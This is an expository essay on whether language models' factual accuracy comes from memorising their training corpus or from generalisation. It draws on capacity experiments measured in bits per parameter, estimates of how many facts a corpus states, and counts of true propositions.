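# Can memorising the training corpus explain why language models get facts right?

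## What would it mean for memorisation alone to explain factual accuracy?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a very large but finite collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store whatever it learns from the corpus. The model can then answer many factual questions without consulting the documents. It might get a fact right because it has retained what some document states (memorisation), or because it has inferred something that no document states (generalisation). Researchers disagree about how much of a model's accuracy each of these explains.

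Thousands of documents give Paris as the capital of France, so a model that answers "Paris" may simply have kept what they state. The birth date of a deputy harbour master in a small port might appear on only one web page. A model that gives the date correctly has presumably kept something from that page, because nothing else in the corpus would reveal it. A model might also correctly add 4,816,209,377 and 7,052,618,845. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than the number of tokens in any corpus (a token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, about three quarters of an English word on average), so almost certainly no document states this sum. Memorisation is therefore a plausible explanation for the capital and a possible one for the birth date, but it cannot explain the sum.

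### How training turns text into weights

The parameters start as random numbers, and the model's first predictions are no better than chance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how training improves them. At each of billions of steps, the model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and predicts the next token. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the discrepancy. The usual measure of discrepancy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1024.

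This measure does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose nine documents in ten give one birthplace for a painter and the tenth gives another. The predictions with the lowest average penalty put 90% on the common answer and 10% on the rare one, whichever is right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise notes that the training text has no "true" or "false" labels, only examples of fluent language. A model fresh from this training has "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language", in the words of Millière and Buckner. Developers can reduce untruthful output later by tuning the model on human rankings of its answers. During the main training, though, truth matters only indirectly, because people write down the right capital of France far more often than a wrong one.

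The training objective does not reward pure copying either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a program that reproduces a random document from an error-free corpus. The program never states a falsehood, but it fails at the training task, which is to match the whole distribution of text that the corpus was sampled from. They prove that a model that does this task well should still make certain kinds of error, even if every document in the corpus is correct. Training therefore pushes models beyond reciting documents, but their *correct* answers may still come entirely from those documents.

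### Three senses of memorisation

People who say that a model "just memorises" may have any of three claims in mind.

One sense of memorisation is verbatim memorisation, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines as the exact reproduction of training data. The standard test is to split a training document in two, prompt the model with the beginning and check whether it produces the rest token for token. A stricter notion, k-eidetic memorisation, covers strings that occur in at most k training examples and can be extracted with a prompt.

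Another claim is that the model stores facts and can reword them, which is fact memorisation. To study it separately from copying, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, generated news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events, so that no other text could supply the answers. They mixed these into the training text of existing models at a rate of 5% and then asked the models questions about the events. They report that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any document that contains it. Terse lists of the invented facts improved the answers least, and documents in varied styles helped more. One would not expect this if storing a fact were a by-product of storing a string. However, some of their measurements suggest that the models learned the gist of the fictional material rather than individual facts.

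The last claim is about why a model gives the correct answer rather than another. The frequency explanation is that the corpus states the correct answer often, and more often than the alternatives. Someone could accept that models store facts but reject this explanation, for example because they think models tend to give the answer that fits best with everything else they have learned.

An extreme version of "memorisation alone" is a lookup table, a list of inputs paired with outputs that can answer only the inputs on its list. In 1981 Ned Block imagined such a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose makers had stored a suitable reply to every question a judge might ask. Millière and Buckner propose treating the suspicion that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis and asking what evidence would refute it. If the table holds strings from the corpus, very little evidence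 is enough, and no experiment with trillions of tokens is needed. The harbour master's page might read "born in Hull on 3 May 1961". A user who asks "When is his birthday?" has typed a string that the page does not contain, so a correct reply already goes beyond copying.

The version worth testing combines fact memorisation with the frequency explanation. Fact memorisation alone does not explain which answer the model will give when documents disagree. The frequency explanation needs fact memorisation because a thousand differently worded sentences about Paris add up to a frequent fact only if the model treats them as stating the same thing. Together they make the testable claim that a model gets a fact right when documents state it often enough, follows the majority when they conflict, and does no better than a guess when no document states the answer.

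### Generalisation, and the facts that allow it

Generalisation here means correctly giving an answer that no training document states, using regularities learned from other text. (The next section divides memorisation from generalisation more formally, in bits.) Whether generalisation is possible depends on the fact.

An atomic fact is a single relation between a subject and a value, such as a person and a birth date. Some atomic facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else implies them, so a learner must either read them or guess. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They contrast such facts with systematic ones like 572 < 120523, which a learner can predict once it has learned the rule. Systematic facts are derivable, meaning that they follow from a rule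 or from other facts. A comparison of two people's heights is also derivable, given the heights.

No rule predicts a person's birthday, so a guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A larger model would have no rule to apply either. OpenAI notes that spelling, by contrast, follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow.

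Some facts that follow from a rule are also stated in the training corpus. Countless documents state that 2 + 2 = 4, so a correct answer does not show whether the model added or remembered. A correct answer to the ten-digit sum is more informative because the model can only get it by adding. Other facts are partly derivable. A surname may hint at a nationality, and a model that uses the hint will beat chance over many people without having read about any of them. That counts as generalisation, though it is weak and unreliable.

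Paraphrased questions are an awkward case, because a document states the answer but in different words from the question. Under the definitions above, a correct answer is fact memorisation. This assumes that the model understands language well enough to recognise the same meaning in different words, an ability that no list of stored sentences would supply. The answer still counts as memorisation, even if that ability is the most interesting part, because the dispute is about where the facts come from, and here they come from the document.

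Real models handle paraphrase less cleanly than the definition suggests. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks, checked that the meaning had not changed, and gave every version to 13 models with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically moved by five percentage points or less, but for up to 23% of questions the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the versions. Those differences can include switches between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 9.1% on the original wording and 6.8% by the most common grade across versions, while its grade changed on 21.8% of the questions. Changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 15.9 of those points (9.1 + 6.8), so the rest must be switches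 between a wrong answer and no answer.

A language model can answer a question correctly when its subject goes by one name and incorrectly when it goes by another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, changing only the name used for the subject of each question. The open model Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked for that of Jack Back, a pseudonym of his. Models handled changes of spelling or punctuation well, but did worse with aliases and abbreviations. The paper concludes that fact memorisation is neither tied to one name nor independent of names. That seems right, although the pseudonyms may test more than wording. If no document gives Jack Back's occupation, the model has to derive it by combining two facts, who he is and what Guetta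 does.

### Accuracy without search and without long reasoning

The accuracy that memorisation might explain is closed-book accuracy, the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly without search or supplied documents. A product that searches the web may take its answer from a page it has just retrieved, in which case a correct answer reveals little about the model's weights.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores models separately on closed-book questions and on questions they answer with a search tool. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the closed-book questions and 83.8% on the search questions, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. Still, a model can evidently miss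 most of the closed-book questions and do well with a search tool. The closed-book set is hard by design, since it includes only questions that had proved challenging for a group of open models.

A closed-book score also depends on how readily a model guesses. OpenAI reports similar SimpleQA accuracy for o4-mini (24%) and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini (22%), but o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the later model declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Some unknown share of o4-mini's correct answers were therefore lucky guesses.

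Reasoning before answering complicates the question further. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a test of knowledge across many fields, reported a top accuracy of 39%, shared by Grok 4 and by GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Reasoning helps with plain facts, where a benefit is less expected than in sums and puzzles. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning on questions that mostly need a single fact. Reasoning raised accuracy, and questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

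Part of the gain did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a cleaned version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The extra tokens let the network do more computation. The content also matters. A short list of related facts drawn from the reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit when the model answered directly. Some prompts to reason have little effect. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" improved GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons anyway, by only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of trivia and search-engine questions.

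Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, help explain why reasoning improves factual accuracy. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall 25–33%. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. Models may sometimes have inferred the missing word from the passage, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable cases. If their interpretation is right, reasoning often retrieves stored facts that a model fails to recall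 when asked directly, and better scores with reasoning are then no evidence of generalisation. When a model does a sum, however, written reasoning can carry out the derivation itself. The two effects need separate explanations, and the claim about memorisation is best tested on direct closed-book answers.

### The argument from size

Some people think that no experiment is necessary, because the size of the corpus already rules memorisation out. Their argument goes like this:

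1. The corpus is finite, so it states only a finite number of truths.
2. The truths that someone might ask a model about outnumber the truths that the corpus states.
3. Language models are factually accurate.
4. Therefore their accuracy comes from generalisation and not from memorisation.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and sums of large numbers are enough to establish the second. The third is a problem because it does not specify which truths models are accurate on, and even a single model's accuracy varies widely with the questions. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems and answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. These sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but no single figure measures the model's factual accuracy.

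The usual factual benchmarks also do not sample from all truths, because their makers need a documented answer to grade against. Cheng and colleagues required Wikipedia to support every closed-book answer, Calderon and colleagues extracted their facts from Wikipedia articles, and Nishida and colleagues dropped any fact without a corresponding Wikipedia page. High scores on such questions would show that models are accurate on truths found in documents, which is what someone who believes in memorisation would predict. The argument's conclusion follows only if models are accurate on truths that the corpus leaves out, and premise 3 does not include that claim.

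## How many facts does a corpus state, and how many can the weights hold?

A language model can have memorised the facts it gets right only if its corpus states them and its parameters have room for them. Researchers have to estimate how many facts a corpus states, because nobody can read it all and count them. How much the parameters can hold is easier to measure, because researchers can train small models on data whose information content they know exactly.

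### From tokens to distinct facts

Open models are the better basis for a calculation, because laboratories that keep their models closed do not publish even the number of parameters (Li, 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) uses the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, some 2,000 times the length of English Wikipedia, which has around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words (Pew Research Center, 2026).

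The next step is to guess how many words it takes, on average, to state one atomic fact. The densest prose gives a lower limit. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) includes a sample of the artificial biographies used to train its models, which states six facts (a birth date, a birth city, a university and so on) in 54 words, or nine words per fact. Most web text states far fewer facts per word, since it includes opinions, advertisements, instructions, fiction and computer code. If the average is one factual statement per 50 words, with 20 and 200 as the outer limits, the corpus contains about 225 billion factual statements, with a range of 56 to 560 billion.

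Many of these repeat one another. Developers remove duplicate documents before training, but two differently worded articles can state the same fact, and both stay in. To get from statements to distinct facts, one has to assume something about how repetition is distributed. Li describes knowledge on the web as following Zipf's law, a pattern in which the item ranked r occurs in proportion to 1/r. If there are N distinct facts and the rarest appears once, the fact ranked r appears N/r times, and the total number of statements is

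N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N × (ln N + 0.58).

Setting this equal to 225 billion gives N ≈ 9.6 billion, so that each fact appears about 23 times on average.

| | Sparse text | Middle assumption | Dense text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per factual statement (assumed) | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Factual statements in 15 trillion tokens | 56 billion | 225 billion | 560 billion |
| Distinct facts under Zipf's law | 2.5 billion | 9.6 billion | 23 billion |
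| Space needed at 20–40 bits per fact | 6–13 GB | 24–48 GB | 58–115 GB |

The curve is plainly wrong for the most common facts, since it implies that the single most common one makes up one statement in 23. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, as a plausible guess rather than a count, that one pass through Common Crawl (a huge public archive of web pages) might present the capital of the United States a million times. If no fact appears more often than that, the middle estimate rises from 9.6 billion to about 15 billion distinct facts. Ten billion is a reasonable round number, but it could easily be several times too high or too low. Some of these facts also follow from others, so the number of *independent* facts is smaller.

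Wikidata, the database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, held about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025. On the middle estimate, the corpus states roughly six times as many facts. The two only partly overlap. About a third of Wikidata's items are metadata for scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, and the database's most used property records that one work cites another. Few people would ask a language model about such records. The corpus also states many facts that no volunteer has entered in Wikidata, such as the opening hours of a café in 2014.

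### Why a few facts take up most of the statements

On the smooth Zipf curve, half of all distinct facts appear fewer than twice. One fact in a hundred appears at least 100 times, and one in a thousand appears at least 1,000 times. That last group, about 9.6 million facts, accounts for 71% of all the factual statements in the corpus.

Three things produce this unevenness, and their effects compound. People write far more about some subjects than others. Within a subject, they return to the same few attributes, so match reports name a footballer's club but almost never his secondary school. Other people then copy what has been written. News sites reprint agency stories, shops reuse manufacturers' descriptions, and quiz pages recycle one another's questions. The harbour master's birth date is rare for all three reasons, since few people write about him, fewer mention his birthday, and nobody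 copies the page.

Even a database that aims to record each fact once records far more facts about some entities than others. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, cleaned a copy of Wikidata by dropping web addresses, images, coordinates and any subject without a Wikipedia page. That left 46 million facts about 10.5 million entities. More than 4 million of the entities appeared only once or twice, while 530,000 appeared more than 16 times. The most common 5% of the 2,157 relations accounted for 40.8 million facts. These figures don't measure how often anyone repeats a fact.

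Facts that everyone takes for granted can also be rare in a corpus. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, observe that a model will easily learn to connect Barack Obama with the phrase "U.S. President" but may have less chance to learn that he is a human being, because writers seldom mention it.

### What counts as information about the corpus

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 128 billion bits, or 16 GB, of information. Trained models store far less than this, because many different parameter settings give nearly the same predictions. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to measure how much a model stores.

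Such an experiment needs a measure that gives a model no credit for text it could have predicted anyway. Morris and colleagues define *unintended memorisation* as the information a model holds about its dataset beyond what a model of the true distribution supplies. With X for the dataset, Θ for the model of the true distribution and Θ̂ for the trained model, the definition is

mem(X) = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

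where H is the number of bits needed to describe X to someone who already has whatever stands after the bar. In practice a reference model stands in for the true distribution. A text to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode with that model's help, and the saving that the trained model brings over the reference is the amount memorised.

In the harbour master example, a reference model that can predict English and the usual form of such pages, but has no information about this man, might give equal probability to every possible birth date in a 60-year range. Encoding the right date then takes 14.4 bits. If the trained model gives that date a probability of one half, encoding it takes only 1 bit, so the trained model has memorised 13.4 bits about the date. For a sum of two large numbers, if the reference model can add, the trained model cannot shorten the encoding of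 the answer, so the memorised amount is zero.

Morris and colleagues call everything the reference supplies "generalisation", which can mislead. Any good reference supplies the capital of France, so they would count a trained model's knowledge of it as generalisation, although the model has plainly memorised a fact. Their measure separates what is peculiar to one dataset from what similar datasets share, so it cannot be used to distinguish facts that documents state from facts that a model derives.

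### Random strings and the figure of 3.6 bits

To measure capacity alone, Morris and colleagues removed everything a model could generalise from. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no part of it helps to predict any other part. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of these sequences. For each model and set, they took the number of bits in the set and subtracted the number needed to encode it with the trained model's help.

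The models memorised small sets of sequences completely. As the sets grew, the amount memorised rose, then levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored nothing about the data.

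The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, because training may not find the parameter settings that store the most. It also comes from models hundreds of times smaller than one with 8 billion parameters. Capacity rose smoothly with model size over the range tested, so it is reasonable to extrapolate to 8 billion parameters, but this doesn't prove that the trend continues that far.

### Once the text no longer fits

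Real text differs from random strings because a model can predict much of it from general patterns. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing duplicates with unusual care. A model stored the passages individually as long as they fitted within its capacity. Its predictions of new text got worse as the set approached that limit. Once the set exceeded it, the predictions improved quickly and unintended memorisation fell. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and that this shared information improves its predictions of new text.

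The change also appeared when the models were given the first 32 tokens of a training passage to complete. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage correctly. With larger sets the rate fell, but it levelled off above zero, at nearly the same rate as for passages the models had never seen. So for a large training set without duplicates, a correct completion no longer indicated that the model had stored the passage.

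They also asked whether one can tell that a passage was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. Their fitted formula implies that this test does no better than chance for an average passage once a model has been trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The Llama 3 model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. They checked the formula on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it was accurate at the ends of the range but overestimated the test's success by up to nine percentage points in the middle.

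This is good evidence that large models do not store the average passage of their corpus, but it is weaker evidence about facts. Deduplication removed repeated passages, which a model is most likely to memorise. A model may also retain a fact that appears in a thousand different passages without retaining any of those passages.

### Facts take more room than random strings

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the storage of facts directly. They invented people and gave each a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, along with a working city determined by the employer. They generated biographies from 50 sentence templates per attribute, varying the wording each time a person appeared. Recording the random values takes 47.6 bits per person: 16 for the birth date, 1 for gender and between 6 and 9 for each of the others. With 10 million people and 160 million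 possible names, recording which names exist takes about 4 more bits per person. Names and values together come to roughly 516 million bits.

To measure how much of this a model had learned, they added up its prediction error on the names and values only. A phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from" contains no knowledge in their sense, so predicting it did not count. At best, models of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Whenever a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned it almost perfectly, so about 290 million parameters would be enough for the 10 million people. The width and depth of the network made little difference. After further training on questions and answers, the models could also answer questions about the people, so they had stored the facts and not just the sentences.

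That result required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens came from irrelevant "junk" text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 appearances, the junk reduced stored knowledge by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a marker before the useful text, much as a web address precedes a page, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

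Why do Allen-Zhu and Li find about 2 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues 3.6? Part of the answer is that they count different things. Every token of a random string counts toward the total, whereas a biography also requires the model to handle names of several tokens, changing word order and English phrasing, none of which earns any credit. Training time differs as well. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so a model working on 36,000 sequences saw each of them some 57,000 times. They themselves describe the lower figure as an estimate made by quantisation, the rounding of parameters to fewer bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li derived it from prediction error and used rounding only as a further test. (Rounding to 8 bits did no harm, and rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.)

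More recent work suggests that phrasing and training time don't fully explain the gap between the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on random facts, using one token each for subject, relation and value instead of English sentences. They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times, but still found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at their larger dataset sizes. The comparison is not clean, because they required perfect recall of the entire dataset, while the random-string measurement counts partial recall. For estimating how many facts fit, about 2 bits per parameter is the safer figure, and 3.6 is better treated as optimistic.

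### Earlier counts, and a dispute about scaling

Heinzerling and Inui made one of the first attempts to fill a language model with facts on purpose. They turned Wikidata entries into simple sentences and trained networks of different sizes to supply the missing value. With one error in five allowed, a network with 55 million parameters held one million facts and one with 160 million parameters held 7 million. They described the growth as linear and concluded that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters could store a sizeable part of Wikidata, if not all of it. A ready-made list of 6 million entities made the task easier, since each answer only had to land near the right entry and the trained parameters did not have to store the entities' names.

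Four years later, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on facts from a commercial table of 10 million Chinese companies, such as their founding dates and legal representatives. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could recall with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and a line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million (both figures exclude the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token). Capacity also grew with the number of epochs, or passes through the data, and levelled off at around 1,000. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models could memorise hardly any facts at 95% accuracy.

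Lu and colleagues also tested whether redundant facts take up less space in the weights, as they would in a compressed file. In most cases they didn't. Learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took as much space as learning two unrelated facts. Learning two companies' longitudes along with the difference between them saved no space either. But when two fields for the same company were closely linked, such as its type and its type code, learning one made the other easier to learn.

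Basareh and colleagues dispute some of this, arguing that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned too few training settings for their models to reach full capacity. When they tuned more thoroughly, facts with a logical structure (symmetric relations, or a third relation that follows from two others) needed a smaller network than random facts did. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, that saving disappeared. Inadequate training may therefore partly explain why models failed to exploit redundancy. However, the largest dataset in the study had 49,920 facts, and it is unclear whether anyone tunes commercial models well enough to get the same saving.

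Their more striking claim is that capacity grows exponentially with the network's width, so the parameters needed for N facts grow far more slowly than N. This holds only if the parameter count excludes the embedding table. For 49,920 random facts, the rest of the network had 4,617 parameters, while the facts contained about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters hold fewer than 150,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the table, which made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, the result returns to about 2 bits per parameter and the curve flattens out.

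There is some evidence that total size also limits what commercial-scale models know. Li asked 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a set of factual questions ranging from easy to very obscure. The logarithm of a model's total parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not know detectably more than older ones of the same size, although efficiency on reasoning benchmarks has improved rapidly. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The total parameter count of these models predicted their knowledge better than the number of parameters in use did. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

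### The text does not fit, but the facts might

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at about 4 bytes each, make some 60 TB of raw text, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues give the size of the same corpus as "around 7TB". That is less than half a byte per token, which is too little for uncompressed text, though an excellent compressor might approach it. Compressed size is arguably the fairer comparison, since a model need not store what it can predict, but even 7 TB is almost 2,000 times what the model can hold. Spread evenly, its capacity is one bit for every 520 tokens. Such a model can therefore memorise verbatim only a tiny part of what it read.

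Storing a fact takes much less space than storing the text that states it. Li estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if the plausible range is known. A value that could be any of Wikidata's roughly 123 million entities takes at most 27 bits. The subject's name adds a few more bits per statement when it is shared across all the statements about that subject. An allowance of 20 to 40 bits per statement therefore seems fair, although long identifiers need more. At that rate, all 1.65 billion Wikidata statements take up between 4 and 8 GB.

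At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 GB, which is 55 to 110 times the space needed for every statement in Wikidata. At 2 bits, it could hold 250 GB, or at least 30 times the space needed. The same parameters also have to store grammar, several languages and knowledge of programming, so not all of this capacity is available for facts. But even a tenth of the lower figure, 25 GB, would hold every Wikidata statement three times over.

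The size of a Wikidata file also provides a check that doesn't assume a number of bits per statement. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) describes an edition of Wikidata that keeps only the best-ranked value or values for each property and leaves out qualifiers and references. It contains 8.08 billion triples, the subject–relation–value units in which Wikidata exports its contents, in a compressed file of 39 GB, or about 39 bits per triple. The trillion-parameter model's 450 GB capacity is more than eleven times the size of this file.

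Lu and colleagues did a similar calculation but were more pessimistic. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, and they called memorising all public facts "almost implausible" in ordinary training. But they counted 15 billion triples in Wikidata, which also stores names in every language, qualifiers and references as triples, and so has nearly ten times as many triples as statements. For 1.65 billion statements, their linear estimate gives about 110 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models have.

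A trillion-parameter model could also hold the larger set of facts in the corpus itself, on the middle estimate of ten billion facts. At 20 to 40 bits each, they need 25 to 50 GB, and the model could store 125 GB even at the rate of 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts presented 100 times. The 8-billion-parameter model could store only 2 GB at 2 bits per parameter, which is enough for 400 to 800 million facts, less than a tenth of the total.

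A model with room for a fact will not necessarily learn it in training. He et al. kept training existing models on their 46 million Wikidata facts. The larger of their two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion parameters, scored 82 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. At 40 bits per fact, the whole set needs only 0.14 bits per parameter, so a lack of space can hardly explain the errors. On the Zipf curve, only about 96 million of the 9.6 billion distinct facts appear 100 times or more, and those would fill less than half a gigabyte. Too little repetition may well limit what a very large model learns long before a lack of space does, which is why the frequency of a fact matters so much to whether a model can recall it.

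## How many true propositions are there, and how many are independent?

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens states perhaps ten billion distinct facts. There are infinitely many truths that someone could ask a model about, but most of them follow from others. For example, anyone who knows the latitudes of two cities can work out which is further north without reading a document that compares them. How much a model must learn therefore depends on how much independent information the truths contain, as well as how many there are.

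### Why the truths never run out

Arithmetic alone contains infinitely many truths, since n + 1 is greater than n for every whole number n. A single ordinary fact can also imply infinitely many others. If a country has six million inhabitants, it has fewer than seven million, fewer than eight million, and so on. Philosophers of mind face the same problem with people's beliefs, and some reply that a person stores only a few beliefs and quickly derives the rest when needed.

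Any finite set of facts can be expanded by negation, conjunction and comparison. The denial of a false statement is true, so each wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" yields another truth. Joining n truths with "and" gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations (counting each truth on its own as one), so 195 statements about capitals give about 5 × 10⁵⁸. If n people all have different heights, there are n(n − 1)/2 truths about who is taller than whom.

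In *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, Plantinga and Grim (1993) debate Grim's argument that there are too many truths to form a set. Suppose there were a set T of all truths. For each subset of T, there is a different truth about whether that subset contains a particular member, such as the truth that Paris is the capital of France. So there are at least as many truths as subsets of T. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members, so T must leave some truths out.

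Alvin Plantinga agrees that there is no set of all truths, but denies that anyone needs such a set to talk about all propositions. Grim responds with a version of his argument phrased in terms of properties and relations, and Plantinga rejects one of its premises. Lembke (2012) sides with Plantinga and considers Grim's argument self-referentially incoherent.

This disagreement doesn't matter for language models, because a question to a model is a finite string of characters. An infinite set has far more subsets than there are finite strings, so nobody could ever type most of the truths that Grim's argument concerns. Even if questions were limited to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Most are gibberish, but the truths that fit within the limit still vastly outnumber the sentences in any corpus. A few finite families of truths are enough to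 show this.

### Capitals, cities, sums and birth dates

If each of 195 countries has one capital, there are 195 true statements of the form "Paris is the capital of France". Pairing each capital with the other 194 countries gives 195 × 194 = 37,830 true denials, such as "Paris is not the capital of Germany", which few documents state.

The number of comparisons grows faster because each involves a pair. Among 10,000 cities there are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, and each pair gives one true proposition about which city lies further north (ignoring exact ties). Some documents will point out that Rome is further north than New York, because people find it surprising, but hardly any will compare an arbitrary town in Paraguay with one in Laos.

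There are even more true sums. Ten-digit numbers form 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs, each with one true sum, which makes 5.4 million true sums for every token in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

The birth dates of 10,000 unrelated people amount to only 10,000 true propositions, about one for every 5,000 comparisons between cities. Yet specifying the birth dates takes more information than specifying the comparisons.

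### Measuring truths in bits

The measure needed here is description length, the number of bits in the shortest encoding of a body of data or truths. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the description length of a string, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of 10,000 ones has a very short description, because a program can print "1" 10,000 times. The digits of π look random, but a short program can produce them for as long as it runs.

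The table compares two ways of encoding each family of truths. The first stores every answer separately, as a lookup table would, and the second uses the shortest convenient description. Both assume that the system already has the names of the cities, countries and people.

| Truths | Number | Bits to store each answer | Bits in a short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 195 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
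| Denials about those capitals | 37,830 | 37,830 | Almost none beyond the capitals |
| Which of two cities is further north | 49,995,000 | 50 million | 118,000 to 175,000 |
| Sums of two ten-digit numbers | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | A few thousand |
| Birth dates of unrelated people | 10,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If a capital could be any of 10,000 cities, naming it takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and all 195 take about 2,600. The denials then come almost free. Anyone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and that a country has one capital, can deny that Paris or any other city is the capital of Germany. (South Africa has three capitals, so the rule needs a few exceptions, each of which costs some bits.)

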